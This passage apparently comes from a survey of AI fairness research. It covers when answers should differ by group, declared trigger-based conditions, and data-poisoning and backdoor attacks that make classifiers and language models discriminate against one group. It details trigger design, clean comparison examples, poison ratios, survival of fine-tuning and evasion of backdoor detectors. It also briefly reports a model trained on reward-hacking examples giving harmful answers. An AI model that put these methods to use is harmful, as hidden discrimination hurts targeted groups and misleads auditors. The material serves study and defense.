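| Two-stage method | 90% | 14% |
| Two-stage method with correct labels supplied | 92% | 80% |

Debiasing prompts and the two-stage method both mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. In the first stage of the two-stage method, the model labeled 97 percent of the questions "difference", although that label is right for only half of them. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, the model did well on both halves, so it could act on the right label but couldn't work out which label was right. The right label depends on whether Black Americans are underrepresented in the occupation, so postsecondary teachers and sewing machine operators get different answers. The model may not know the employment figures, in which case the problem is a lack of knowledge after all.

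Whether the labels were correct hardly mattered on the offensive statements. GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score was 43.9 percent with correct labels and 42.7 percent with wrong ones, compared with 27.1 percent for direct answers. The two-stage prompt helped, but apparently for some reason other than the judgment it was meant to draw out.

Zhang and colleagues also searched seven open models for neurons whose activity changed with the label. Switching off the "difference" neurons lowered accuracy on questions that call for a distinction by 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons. In six of the seven models, the "equal" neurons were more active than the "difference" neurons in over 70 percent of scenarios when the model answered directly. These results are decent evidence that the models represent both ideas, but weaker evidence that they use equality as a shortcut. The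 first row of the table is evidence against such a shortcut, since GPT-5.6 Luna favored one group in more than half of the cases that called for equal treatment.

A model's default may depend on how the question is asked. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B only whether a correct answer would require recognizing a group difference. The model answered yes 88.6 percent of the time, although yes was correct only 50.2 percent of the time, and it was right on only 11 percent of the questions that called for equal treatment. They then trained it on explanations written by a larger model that had been given the correct labels. Accuracy on the equal-treatment questions rose to 73 percent, while accuracy on the questions that required recognizing a difference stayed at about 65 percent.

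The training had a side effect that Pan and colleagues call harm drift. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the original model gave the wrong but harmless answer that hiring should depend on qualifications. The trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Explanations became more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test questions, often because they no longer included an objection to a harmful assumption. Further training on safer explanations reduced the number to 119. But those safer explanations came from the same test questions used to measure the improvement, so the further training may work less well on new questions.

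### Who labels the pairs

A developer who wants both kinds of behavior has to sort the pairs before training. Demir and colleagues used three labels.

| Label | What the answers should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice, with the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Differ, because the attribute changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
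| Agnostic | Either match or differ | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair counted as dependent if one version of the prompt was factually impossible, if the two answers had to list different people, if the attribute changed a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerned a resource that differs between groups. Even among the pairs drawn from health questions, only 87 of 1,144 were dependent.

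Demir and colleagues wrote the labeling policy with domain experts, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it. The policy leans toward equal treatment. It treats positively framed requests as invariant by default, and the model must cite the specific content that should differ to label a pair dependent. If the prompt doesn't settle whether the answers should differ, the model labels the pair agnostic.

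A dependent label also doesn't justify every difference between answers. The instructions for the judge models cap a response's tone score at 1 out of 4 if it reassures women more or gives men more technical detail. To score well for using the attribute, a response has to contain a specific claim or recommendation that makes it better than an answer that ignored the attribute. For example, the woman with abdominal pain should hear about ectopic pregnancy, but she doesn't need a gentler tone than the man.

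Demir and colleagues call their labels "contestable normative claims". They plan to release the pairs but not the scoring instructions or the division into training and test sets, so that nobody takes their judgments for ground truth. The caution is understandable, but withholding the instructions makes the judgments harder to contest, because someone who thinks that a Black user asking about savings should hear about programs for Black families can't see the rule they would need to argue with.

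Applying invariance methods only to pairs whose answers should stay the same doesn't fully protect the pairs whose answers should depend on the attribute. When Demir and colleagues did this while training on a mixture of both, judges' ratings of the dependent answers stayed about the same, while plain reinforcement learning lowered them. But their preferred method did worse than plain reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions that require a distinction between groups.

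### Conditions that a developer declares

Some developers have good reasons for training a model to answer differently depending on the user's group, although this technically resembles a backdoor. For example, a hospital's chatbot might give clinicians detailed dosing information and refer patients to a pharmacist.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, embrace the resemblance. They describe a useful condition by its trigger T, a rule A for detecting the trigger, and the desired behavior U:

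output = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

where f is the ordinary model. Their benchmark covers four uses: a stricter safety mode, a chosen writing style, a statement of which model is answering, and access control, in which a phrase in the operator's instructions unlocks privileged medical answers. Without the phrase, the model gives a disclaimer or a referral.

Across four open models, the special behavior appeared on average in 97 percent of cases with the trigger, and in under 2 percent without it. Access control on Gemma-2 9B was the weakest, at 82 percent. Later training on other material, especially code, weakened some of the conditions, so an operator who relies on one should retest it after each update.

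Li and colleagues argue that intent and governance determine whether such a mechanism is a threat or a safety feature. But intent is hard to audit. Their training data look like a poisoned dataset, since both contain prompts with and without a trigger, and the outputs differ depending on whether the trigger is present.

An auditor can check whether the rule is disclosed, has a stated reason and has a known scope. The hospital can announce the rule, explain that patients may misjudge a dose, and limit the rule to dosing questions and two roles. If patients also get worse answers about billing, the model has gone beyond what the hospital declared. Li and colleagues call for tools that compare a model's conditional behavior with declared policies. Their own triggers are invisible to end users, though, so the declaration has to be made outside the chat.

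Disclosure alone doesn't make a condition acceptable. A bank could announce that it rejects women, give a reason and define the scope precisely. The reason must also hold up when people outside the bank examine it.

### How much room to leave for exceptions

Equal treatment is a strong candidate for the default because anyone can test for it by swapping a word, and because it guards against prejudices that a developer would not admit to. Wang and colleagues think the field fixates on equal treatment partly because it is easy to test for. They argue that a model that ignores groups also ignores past discrimination, which makes it easier to blame those groups for today's disparities. They cite Rawls's principle that inequalities should most benefit the least advantaged.

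Wang and colleagues argue for two kinds of exception. The first rests on undisputed facts, such as the fact that ectopic pregnancy affects only one sex. The second depends on contested views of justice, such as whether past injustice justifies extra help in hiring, and they note that recent US legal trends have moved toward equal treatment. Someone can accept the first kind of exception without accepting the second.

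Others worry that any exception can be used to disguise discrimination. A lender that wants to reject women can usually find a statistic to cite. Supporters of difference awareness also take this worry seriously. Wang and colleagues warn that a distinction in the wrong place is unfair discrimination and makes group differences look fixed, and Pan and colleagues warn that people could use models like theirs to justify improper treatment. The diocese example shows how easily a lawful distinction can turn into a claim that one group is better.

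This worry is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the answers to differ, as Demir and colleagues' policy does, but not to treat every difference as proof of wrongdoing. When a pair's outputs differ, an auditor has to check what justifies the difference before calling it a finding. A doctor can explain the difference for the abdominal pain in one sentence, and a lawyer can cite a statute for the hijab. The bank that approved the man and rejected the otherwise identical woman would have to give a reason of its own. In the medical data, the auditor should worry about pairs whose two answers match.

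## Poisoned data that makes a model discriminate

A developer can teach the bank's model to reject women by attaching different decisions to the two requests in a pair. The bank is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a company that trains models for banks could, and so could someone who secretly tampers with the bank's training data. Researchers have tested such attacks since about 2020, mostly on classifiers.

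### Attackers and their victims

The possible attackers differ mainly in how much of the training they control.

| Attacker | Controls | Possible aims | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A small part of a public dataset | Getting abuse past a filter, discrediting a developer | The targeted group and the developer |
| Data supplier | The whole dataset, but not the training | Favoring some applicants, damaging a customer | The targeted group and the customer |
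| Model owner | The data, the training and the released model | Spreading a view, disadvantaging a group | The targeted group, users and companies that build on the model |

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) describes an attacker who can tamper with training data but never sees the model and has no influence on how a company trains it. Social media companies can download public collections of comments, one of which contains two million, to train filters for toxic language. By tampering with a small part of such a collection, the attacker could make a filter let through abuse of Jewish people, either to sway public opinion or to cause chaos.

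A data company that sells the bank labeled loan requests has a better view of the data because it sees every request and decision. It could match men's requests with women's as carefully as an honest developer would. Experiments in which the attacker can see the whole training set come closest to this case.

A model owner who poisons the training data doesn't have to hide it from anyone during training and only needs to deceive the people who later use or audit the model. The usual advice to protect training data from intruders doesn't help, because the owner is the attacker.

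### Wrong labels for one group

The simplest attack adds examples that resemble members of one group but carry the wrong label. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an outsider who can only add examples and has never seen the real training data, but has similar data to work with. They measured success with two quantities:

target damage = the group's error rate after the attack − its error rate before

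collateral damage = the same difference for everyone else

The attacker wants the first to be large and the second small, so that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

In one test, a small neural network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. When the attacker added two poisoned examples for every example from the targeted group, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4 to 76.7 percent. In another test, poisoning a network that judged people's gender from photographs lowered its accuracy from 100 to 60 percent for Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over, and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The 60 percent figure is probably based on few photographs, since the loss was exactly 40 points at every level of poisoning.

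The second network received only pixels, with no record of anyone's race or age, and still learned to treat the targeted group differently. Deleting the gender column from the bank's data would therefore not rule out such an attack if something else in the requests indicates gender.

Lower accuracy for a group doesn't always mean worse treatment. Most of the Black women in the census example earned less than $50,000, so the poisoned network's extra mistakes probably overstated their incomes. A lender using its predictions might have approved more of these women for loans.

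Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some models have no automatic defense. Suppose a dataset has n examples in k groups, and the model gives every member of a group the most common label in that group's training data. The smallest group has at most n/k examples, so an attacker can make half of its labels wrong by adding at most n/k examples with the opposite label. Nothing in the data then shows which half is right.

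Real neural networks only partly behave like this, and no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments. The proof also doesn't cover defenses that involve people. For example, a bank could have its own staff carefully label some requests from each group and keep them for testing the model, but it would have to know which groups to check.

Jagielski and colleagues tested automatic defenses on groups of similar-looking photographs, not demographic groups, and got erratic results. A filter that removes examples the model fits badly eliminated a 48-point accuracy loss for one group, but another group's loss rose from 24 points to 26. A second filter caught every poisoned example but discarded a quarter of the training data to do so, and the accuracy loss fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

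Later researchers considered the attack weak and easy to detect. Xue and colleagues put its success rate at about 26 percent, even with a poisoning ratio of 50 percent. In their own test on toxic comments, the attack did far more damage, but any ordinary fairness test would have exposed the model. Overall accuracy fell from 89.3 to 71.2 percent, and the accuracy gap between comments about Jewish people and other comments grew from 2.7 to 75.8 percentage points.

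Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, developed a stronger attack of this type, for an attacker who can see the whole training set. Their theory concerns naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence. Let S be an applicant's group (1 for men, 0 for women) and Y the decision (1 for "approve", 0 for "reject"). For an applicant from group s with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the model compares the discriminatory decision, Y = s, with the opposite one by computing

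[P(Y = s) / P(Y = 1 − s)] · [P(S = s | Y = s) / P(S = s | Y = 1 − s)] · ∏ [P(xᵢ | Y = s) / P(xᵢ | Y = 1 − s)]

If the result is above 1, the model makes the discriminatory decision. The first factor is 1 when approvals and rejections are equally common, and the product at the end approaches 1 as salary and the other features become less predictive of the decision. The middle factor grows without limit as the share of approved men and rejected women in the data approaches 100%. The model's decisions then depend only on gender, as in the loan dataset where the developer approves every man and rejects every woman.

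The guarantee requires an unlimited number of poisoned examples and applies only to naive Bayes, but Chan and Tong report that a practical version made several kinds of model less fair with little loss of accuracy. Like the older attack, this one makes the model discriminate all the time, so it goes unnoticed only if nobody monitors how the model treats the targeted group.

### A backdoor that fails one group

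A backdoor can limit the discrimination to inputs that contain a trigger, so tests without the trigger don't detect the discrimination. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an early attempt, the Un-Fair Trojan, which increased the difference between groups' rates of favorable predictions without reducing overall accuracy.

In *Beyond Detection*, Liang, Payani and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers of abusive language with a method they named FABLE. They altered some harmless comments from the data on a minority group and labeled them abusive, aiming to damage both fairness and accuracy. When they tried two versions of the Un-Fair Trojan on a simple classifier of toxic comments, the gap between groups in the share of comments flagged shrank slightly.

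With FABLE, that gap grew only from 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 75.0 to 65.7 percent. A developer would notice the loss of accuracy long before the change in fairness. But in a classifier that Liang and colleagues had trained with a standard debiasing method, the gap grew from 1.1 to 11.2 points, so debiasing didn't protect it.

Even the unpoisoned classifiers were poor. Only 27.4 percent of the comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been right about 72.6 percent of the time, almost as often as those classifiers. The experiments also don't show that FABLE creates a hidden backdoor, where a model looks fair until the trigger appears.

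Xue and colleagues did produce such a model, with an attack called BadFair. The poisoned classifiers were accurate and about as fair as before on ordinary text, but gave wrong answers about one group when the text contained a trigger. In the test on toxic comments, the trigger made the classifier label toxic comments about Jewish people "nontoxic".

They built the attack in steps and tested each one with RoBERTa. In the table below, the success rate is the share of trigger-containing comments that the classifier labeled nontoxic.

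| Training examples that contain the trigger | Success rate, targeted group | Success rate, other group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels for both groups | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| Wrong labels for the targeted group, none from the other group | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| Wrong labels for the targeted group, correct labels for the other | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| The same, with an improved trigger | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

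The second row is surprising because Xue and colleagues had tampered only with comments about Jewish people, yet the trigger worked almost as well on comments about everyone else. During training, the trigger had appeared only in comments labeled nontoxic, so the model could predict the label from the trigger alone, without using the group.

Adding correctly labeled comments about the other group changed that. The trigger text now appeared with wrong labels for one group and right labels for the other, so the model could fit the data only by using both the text and the group. The two sets contain different comments, so they don't form true counterfactual pairs, but they teach the model the same thing as the different-output pairs in the loan data. The correctly labeled comments serve as clean comparison examples, which are harmless training examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack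 the full trigger. Here the full trigger is the trigger text plus the targeted group.

An auditor who looks only for wrong labels would miss half of this attack, because the comments that confine the damage to one group are all correctly labeled.

Across three datasets and three language models, including Llama 3 8B, the success rate for the targeted group averaged above 85 percent, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by about one percentage point. With RoBERTa and a poisoning ratio of only 1 percent, the trigger still worked on 82.2 percent of the comments about Jewish people, but it was less selective and worked on 42.3 percent of the other comments.

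Standard fairness measures on comments without the trigger changed little. The difference in favorable predictions between the groups rose from 14.3 to 18.5 points, and the difference in true positive rates rose from 7.4 to 8.2. Someone might notice the first increase by comparing the model with an unpoisoned copy, but 18.5 points alone would look like the ordinary bias of a toxicity classifier.

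Two programs designed to detect backdoors also did badly. Xue and colleagues tested them on 50 clean and 50 poisoned models. The programs correctly classified at least 94 percent of the models as clean or poisoned when the backdoors were conventional, but only 54 and 58 percent when they were BadFair's. Guessing would give 50 percent. Such programs try to reconstruct a trigger that changes the model's answer for any input, and BadFair's trigger changes it for only one group.

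Xue and colleagues modified one of the programs to search each group separately, and it then classified 14 of 20 models correctly. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The user of the modified program also has to know which attribute the attacker chose.

Unlike a model that always responds to gender, this one needs someone to put the trigger into later inputs. People who post toxic comments can easily add the trigger themselves. In the bank example, a woman has no reason to add a trigger that gets her own request rejected, so the attacker would need access to the application form or the software behind it.

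### Owners who plant the bias

Many organizations download a finished model and train it further on their own data. This often gradually removes a backdoor, as the model overwrites what it learned before. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, tested whether a dishonest provider could plant a discriminatory backdoor that survives this further training.

The researchers worked with multimodal models, which take both images and text, and assumed that the provider controls the original training but not what users do afterward. The provider can guess what kind of data users will have (hospitals will train a medical model on medical images) and can simulate similar training before releasing the model. In the main test, LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. The trigger was meant to make it answer "melanoma" for women while leaving its answers for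 men unchanged. A clinic relying on it might send women for unnecessary biopsies.

At release, the model was correct for 11.3 percent of the women and 60.5 percent of the men when the trigger was present, a gap of 49.2 points. After two rounds of further training on clean data, accuracy rose to 61 to 65 percent for women and about 93 percent for men, which left a gap of 28 to 33 points, depending on the training method. BadFair and a similar older attack, which Luo and Shu adapted for comparison, began with larger gaps of 56 and 64 points but ended with gaps of 6 to 10. On chest X-rays, where the backdoor targeted men, the new attack's gap shrank from 22.7 to about 14 points.

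Further training doesn't always weaken the backdoor. In DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model, it widened the gap on skin photographs from 12 to about 70 points. But when Luo and Shu moved the attack to skin photographs from a different group of patients, the final gaps were only 4.8 points for LLaVA and 8.8 for DeepSeek-VL.

On photographs without the trigger, the model was 8.4 points more accurate for women than for men at release. After the further training, the gap was only 0.6 to 1.5 points, so a clinic that first tested the model then would have seen almost nothing wrong. The comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much of the initial gap came from the backdoor.

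Luo and Shu tried two defenses. Filtering out training examples with unusual internal representations did not stop the gap from growing over the three stages. Removing 30 percent of the neurons reduced the final gap in that test from 14.6 to 5.7 points. They also report that mixing old training data into the new, a common way to prevent forgetting, made the backdoor stronger. That result needs checking, because the figures they compare it with are about twice as high as those in their main results for the same model and data.

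Other owners might want to influence what a chatbot's users believe. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 chatbots to speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. These are topics and not demographic groups, but some of the attacks resemble discrimination by gender in that the topic itself was the trigger. Users would set off the backdoor just by asking about it.

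A language model rated the negativity of the chatbots' answers from 0 to 1. The original 7-billion-parameter chatbot scored 0.13. The most effective attack used the topic as its trigger and trained the chatbot on answers from GPT-4. It raised the average to between 0.37 and 0.48 without changing the chatbot's score on a general knowledge test. The other four methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.29.

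Attempts to make the chatbot more positive barely changed the ratings, which never fell below 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was already positive and that negative answers were easier for it to learn. The scale may be part of the reason, since it gives 0 to any answer without negativity, so a chatbot could go from describing its owner's company fairly to praising it heavily and still get the same score.

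Das and colleagues also tested two ways of removing the bias. Retraining the chatbots to process text more consistently made them less capable and hardly affected the strongest attack, under which negativity still averaged 0.39 to 0.44. The other defense runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces words that the suspect model is far more likely to produce than the clean one. This brought the ratings close to normal with little loss of ability, but it doubles the computation, and anyone who has a comparable clean model could use that instead.

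### Larger models and real systems

Most of these experiments used classifiers or models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models may be no safer. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text classifiers and found that models with more parameters were more vulnerable to wrong labels for one group. They explain that larger models can memorize more about small groups, which allows them to learn a separate rule for one group without changing how they treat anyone else.

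*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the census data varied widely in how easily they could be poisoned. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on simple models in which a group's size did not predict its vulnerability, so an auditor can't safely check only the smallest groups.

The attackers in these studies usually know each example's group because the datasets record it. One collection of news stories didn't, so Xue and colleagues used a list of keywords to find stories about Asia. Their attack made a classifier label those stories as sports, which is a topic error and hardly discrimination against Asian people. An attacker working with loan requests would have to infer gender from names and titles, and any errors would put some applicants in the wrong group.

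There is even less evidence about free-form answers. In BadFair and the multimodal attack, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and the chatbot study involves topics. None of these studies tests whether poisoning could make a chatbot give women vaguer financial advice than men, which would be harder to measure than a wrong label.

None of these papers reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed system to make it discriminate. A gap between groups in a released model isn't evidence of poisoning, since models also pick up biases from ordinary data. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that instead exploits the existing demographic biases of models already in use, without access to their training data or weights.

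## How clean comparison examples strengthen a hidden condition

In the BadFair attack, the poisoned comments had a strong effect even without clean comparison examples, which confined most of that effect to one group. But a model learns almost nothing from some poisoned data unless the training set also includes harmless data of the same kind.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues demonstrate this in *Homeopathic Learning*, named after the pseudoscience that claims diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The hidden behavior in their main experiment is harmless, with a chatbot answering one user in German and everyone else in English.

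### Answering Michael in German

The experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the example of a "teacher" model that is told it loves owls and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers names owls when asked about animals.

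Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 responses as the poisoned examples, all plain lists of integers with no German. The name Michael was the trigger. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

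They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it everyday questions, such as what its favorite color was. After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples, it answered Michael in German 72.0 percent of the time. It still answered everyone else in English, including users with either of two names absent from the training data.

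Adding data also makes training longer, so the researchers trained another copy on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture took. That copy never answered in German either. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0 percent of the time, about as often for unfamiliar names as for Michael. The model also didn't need to see any example more than once. After a single pass through 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean examples, it answered Michael in German 84.0 percent of the time.

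The name was essential. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate fell to zero in all nine versions of the experiment, including some where it had been above 90 percent.

With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the data was poisoned. A repeat of the experiment gave only 36.7 percent for that mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rise and fall appeared both times.

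### Three other experiments

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. The table compares the German experiment with three others. The first two percentage columns show how often the behavior appeared with the trigger, and the last shows how often the model trained on the mixture produced the behavior without the trigger.

| Behavior | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean examples | With clean examples, no trigger |
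|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers | An instruction about passing a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | A white square in the corner of the image | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

In the second experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that has since gone out of use, such as "Arctic Yager". The 600 poisoned answers came from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The 20,000 clean answers, for James and Alice, were names still in use from the same book. The trained model then answered general questions, such as ones about recent advances in military technology, and another language model judged whether the answers had a 19th-century persona.

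That judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted in a related set of runs and found a coherent persona in only 55.5 percent, so the true rate is probably well below 71.9 percent. The researchers also used the smaller model Gemma 3 4B to check whether longer training could explain the increase. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the persona appeared in 77.3 percent of answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples but the same total number of examples and training steps, it appeared in 7.7 percent.

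The third experiment involves inoculation prompting, a safety technique for training on examples of bad behavior. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model associates that behavior with the instruction and behaves well without it. In this experiment, the poisoned examples showed reward hacking on small tasks. For instance, when a definition would be graded on its share of technical terms, the assistant just listed technical terms. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks, with a standard instruction to be helpful.

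Every training set had 970 examples, so the number of training steps was always the same. After training on 970 poisoned examples, 6.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3 percent before training. With only 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the figure was 15.7 percent. When one user worried that a four-year-old niece had swallowed a button battery, the model replied that such batteries are safe to swallow.

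The image experiment shows that clean data can create one behavior and narrow another at the same time. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white square in the corner and wrongly labeled 7. The training data also included correctly labeled images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9.

The poisoned images alone made the network classify almost every 0 to 4 with a white square as a 7. But it also misclassified 83.5 percent of the 0s to 4s without the square, and it rarely misclassified other digits with the square. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the square, the network stopped misclassifying those digits when the square was absent and began misclassifying the other digits when it was present. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the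 network trained on each poisoned image only about 8 times, down from 38.

### Which clean examples have this effect

The clean examples need to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German. In the image experiment, adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of clean 0s to 4s lowered the error rate from 9.8 to 6.2 percent.

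Unrelated data may not protect a model if some matching data remains. In one version of the German experiment, the rate was 33.6 percent when the clean data was all number lists. Replacing half the lists with general instructions reduced it to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who had written the answers.

In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7 percent when the clean data were general instructions and 6.0 percent when they were math word problems. Many of the poisoned tasks were everyday requests such as writing a poem, so the general instructions may have resembled them enough to have a small effect.

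The bird experiment gives the clearest evidence that clean examples strengthen the hidden condition more when they closely match the poisoned ones. With 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, Gemma 3 4B showed the old-fashioned persona in 32.0 percent of its answers to Michael when the clean data used Audubon's surviving names, and in 45.7 percent when it used modern names for a broader selection of birds. The rate was 74.3 percent when the clean data used modern names for the same species as the poisoned examples. Modern names for the same species also had the strongest effect on Qwen3-8B.

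### A regression model of the effect

According to *Homeopathic Learning*, the poisoned data in the German experiment can't show whether the teacher's German instruction goes with the task of continuing a list or with the name Michael, because every poisoned example contains both. The model therefore has to divide the behavior between them somehow.

Let t be the share that the model attributes to the task and g the share that it attributes to the trigger. If t + g = 1, the model fits the poisoned examples perfectly. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, chooses t and g to minimize

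n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but not the behavior, so any t above zero counts as a mistake. The number q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the same task.

The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. The penalty works like adding *a* examples that contain only the task and *c* examples that contain only the trigger, none of which show the behavior. Here *c* is assumed to be much larger than *a*, because a network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name. A small change in the weight on the task is then enough to produce the behavior, and it adds little to the penalty.

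At the minimum, n_p(1 − t − g), (a + q·n_c)t and c·g are all equal. Solving for g, which Clarke and colleagues call L, gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

When Michael asks an everyday question, the trigger is present but the number task is not, so L is also the share of the behavior that should appear in the answer.

Suppose a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000. Without clean data, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Using twenty times as much poison shrinks c/n_p but leaves the 30 unchanged, so L stays at about 0.03. Adding 1,500 matching clean examples reduces the 30 to 0.97 and raises L to 0.44, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data has q = 0, so adding any amount of it leaves L at 0.03.

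The term c/n_p also sets a ceiling that clean data can't raise. The ceiling is 0.77 with 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 with 500. Qwen3-8B similarly needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. When trained with 100,000 clean examples, it never answered in German with 400 poisoned examples, but did so 18.0 percent of the time with 500 and 70.0 percent with 1,500.

Measurements inside the network also fit this explanation. The researchers measured how far the trained models' activations had moved from the original model's toward German. An instruction to answer in German moves them by about 736 units. Training on poison alone moved them by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, but this faint shift never showed in the answers. Training on the mixture moved them by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

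Psychologists have described something similar in animals. Suppose a light and a tone always come just before food, and an animal mainly associates the light with the food. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, showing the light without food weakens that association, which allows the tone's association with food to strengthen. The clean examples correspond to showing the light without food.

The regression model wrongly predicts that poison alone never works, however much there is. Gemma 3 4B began answering Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, and with 200,000 it did so every time. The regression model also doesn't account for networks learning from small batches of examples. In the German experiment, the smallest effective amount of poison was about one example per batch, and when there was too little poison, adding more clean data lowered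 the rate of German answers.

### What this may mean for counterfactual pairs

Clarke and colleagues did not test gender, race or any other group attribute, so the link to counterfactual pairs is an inference.

Suppose someone wants a model to reject women and writes different-output pairs of loan requests. In each pair, the rejected woman's request is the poisoned example and the approved man's request is a closely matched clean example. His request has the same salary, debts and loan amount but lacks both the trigger and the unwanted behavior. With q = 1 and the constants used above, 5,000 rejected requests from women alone give an L of 0.03. Adding the 5,000 matching requests from men raises L to 0.63.

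For a dataset of fixed size, the formula also predicts that the most effective poisoned share is about √q/(1 + √q). When q is 1, this share is one half, the same as in a set of pairs. The real optimum may differ, since the German experiment peaked at around 30 percent.

The effect of the men's requests would depend on what people later ask the model. If people submit loan requests, the men's requests would mainly keep the model from rejecting everyone, much as the clean digits kept the network from misreading digits from 0 to 4 that had no square. If people ask for something else, such as career advice, the rejected requests alone might have little effect, but the pairs might teach the model to treat women worse there too, a hidden condition that neither half of the data would have created alone.

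The clean examples may also determine which feature becomes the trigger. The German-speaking model didn't extend its behavior to all men, since it answered Charlie in English although that name was not in its training data. Its clean examples included men such as James and David, so they distinguished Michael from other men as well as from women. If all the clean examples had come from women, the model might have learned to answer any man in German. Pairs that use many different names and differ only in gender would also direct the model to gender.

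Gender is also more strongly represented in language models than an arbitrary name is, which corresponds to a smaller c in the regression model. With c = 150 instead of 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.25, so clean data would be less necessary.

One result suggests that a model learns a condition more easily when it fits associations the model already has. The researchers trained a model to answer each of five users in a different language. When the users' names suited the languages, such as Wilhelm for German and Dmitri for Russian, the model learned all five conditions, though its Swahili was repetitive. With common American names such as Kevin and Nancy, it learned only the German and French ones. If this holds for group attributes, a condition that matches a stereotype may be easier to teach than an arbitrary one.

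Same-output swaps might work as a defense, because copying each poisoned example under other names, with its output unchanged, would stop the name from distinguishing poisoned from clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest a related step, removing templates or tags that identify the source of some of the data before mixing it with the rest, but they haven't tested it. In the loan data, swapping would spread the rejections evenly between men and women without correcting any of them.

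### How this fits with earlier findings

In earlier studies, adding clean data either had no effect on a backdoor, weakened it, or made it more specific to its trigger. The poisoned data in those studies was generally enough to create the backdoor on its own, which left less room for clean data to strengthen it.

The largest of these studies found that the amount of clean text made almost no difference. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

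Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In their main fine-tuning experiment, the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful questions. For every poisoned example, the data also contained a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals always gave the model a close comparison, while the extra data consisted of harmless instructions that had much less in common with the poisoned examples. The regression model predicts that adding such data has little effect.

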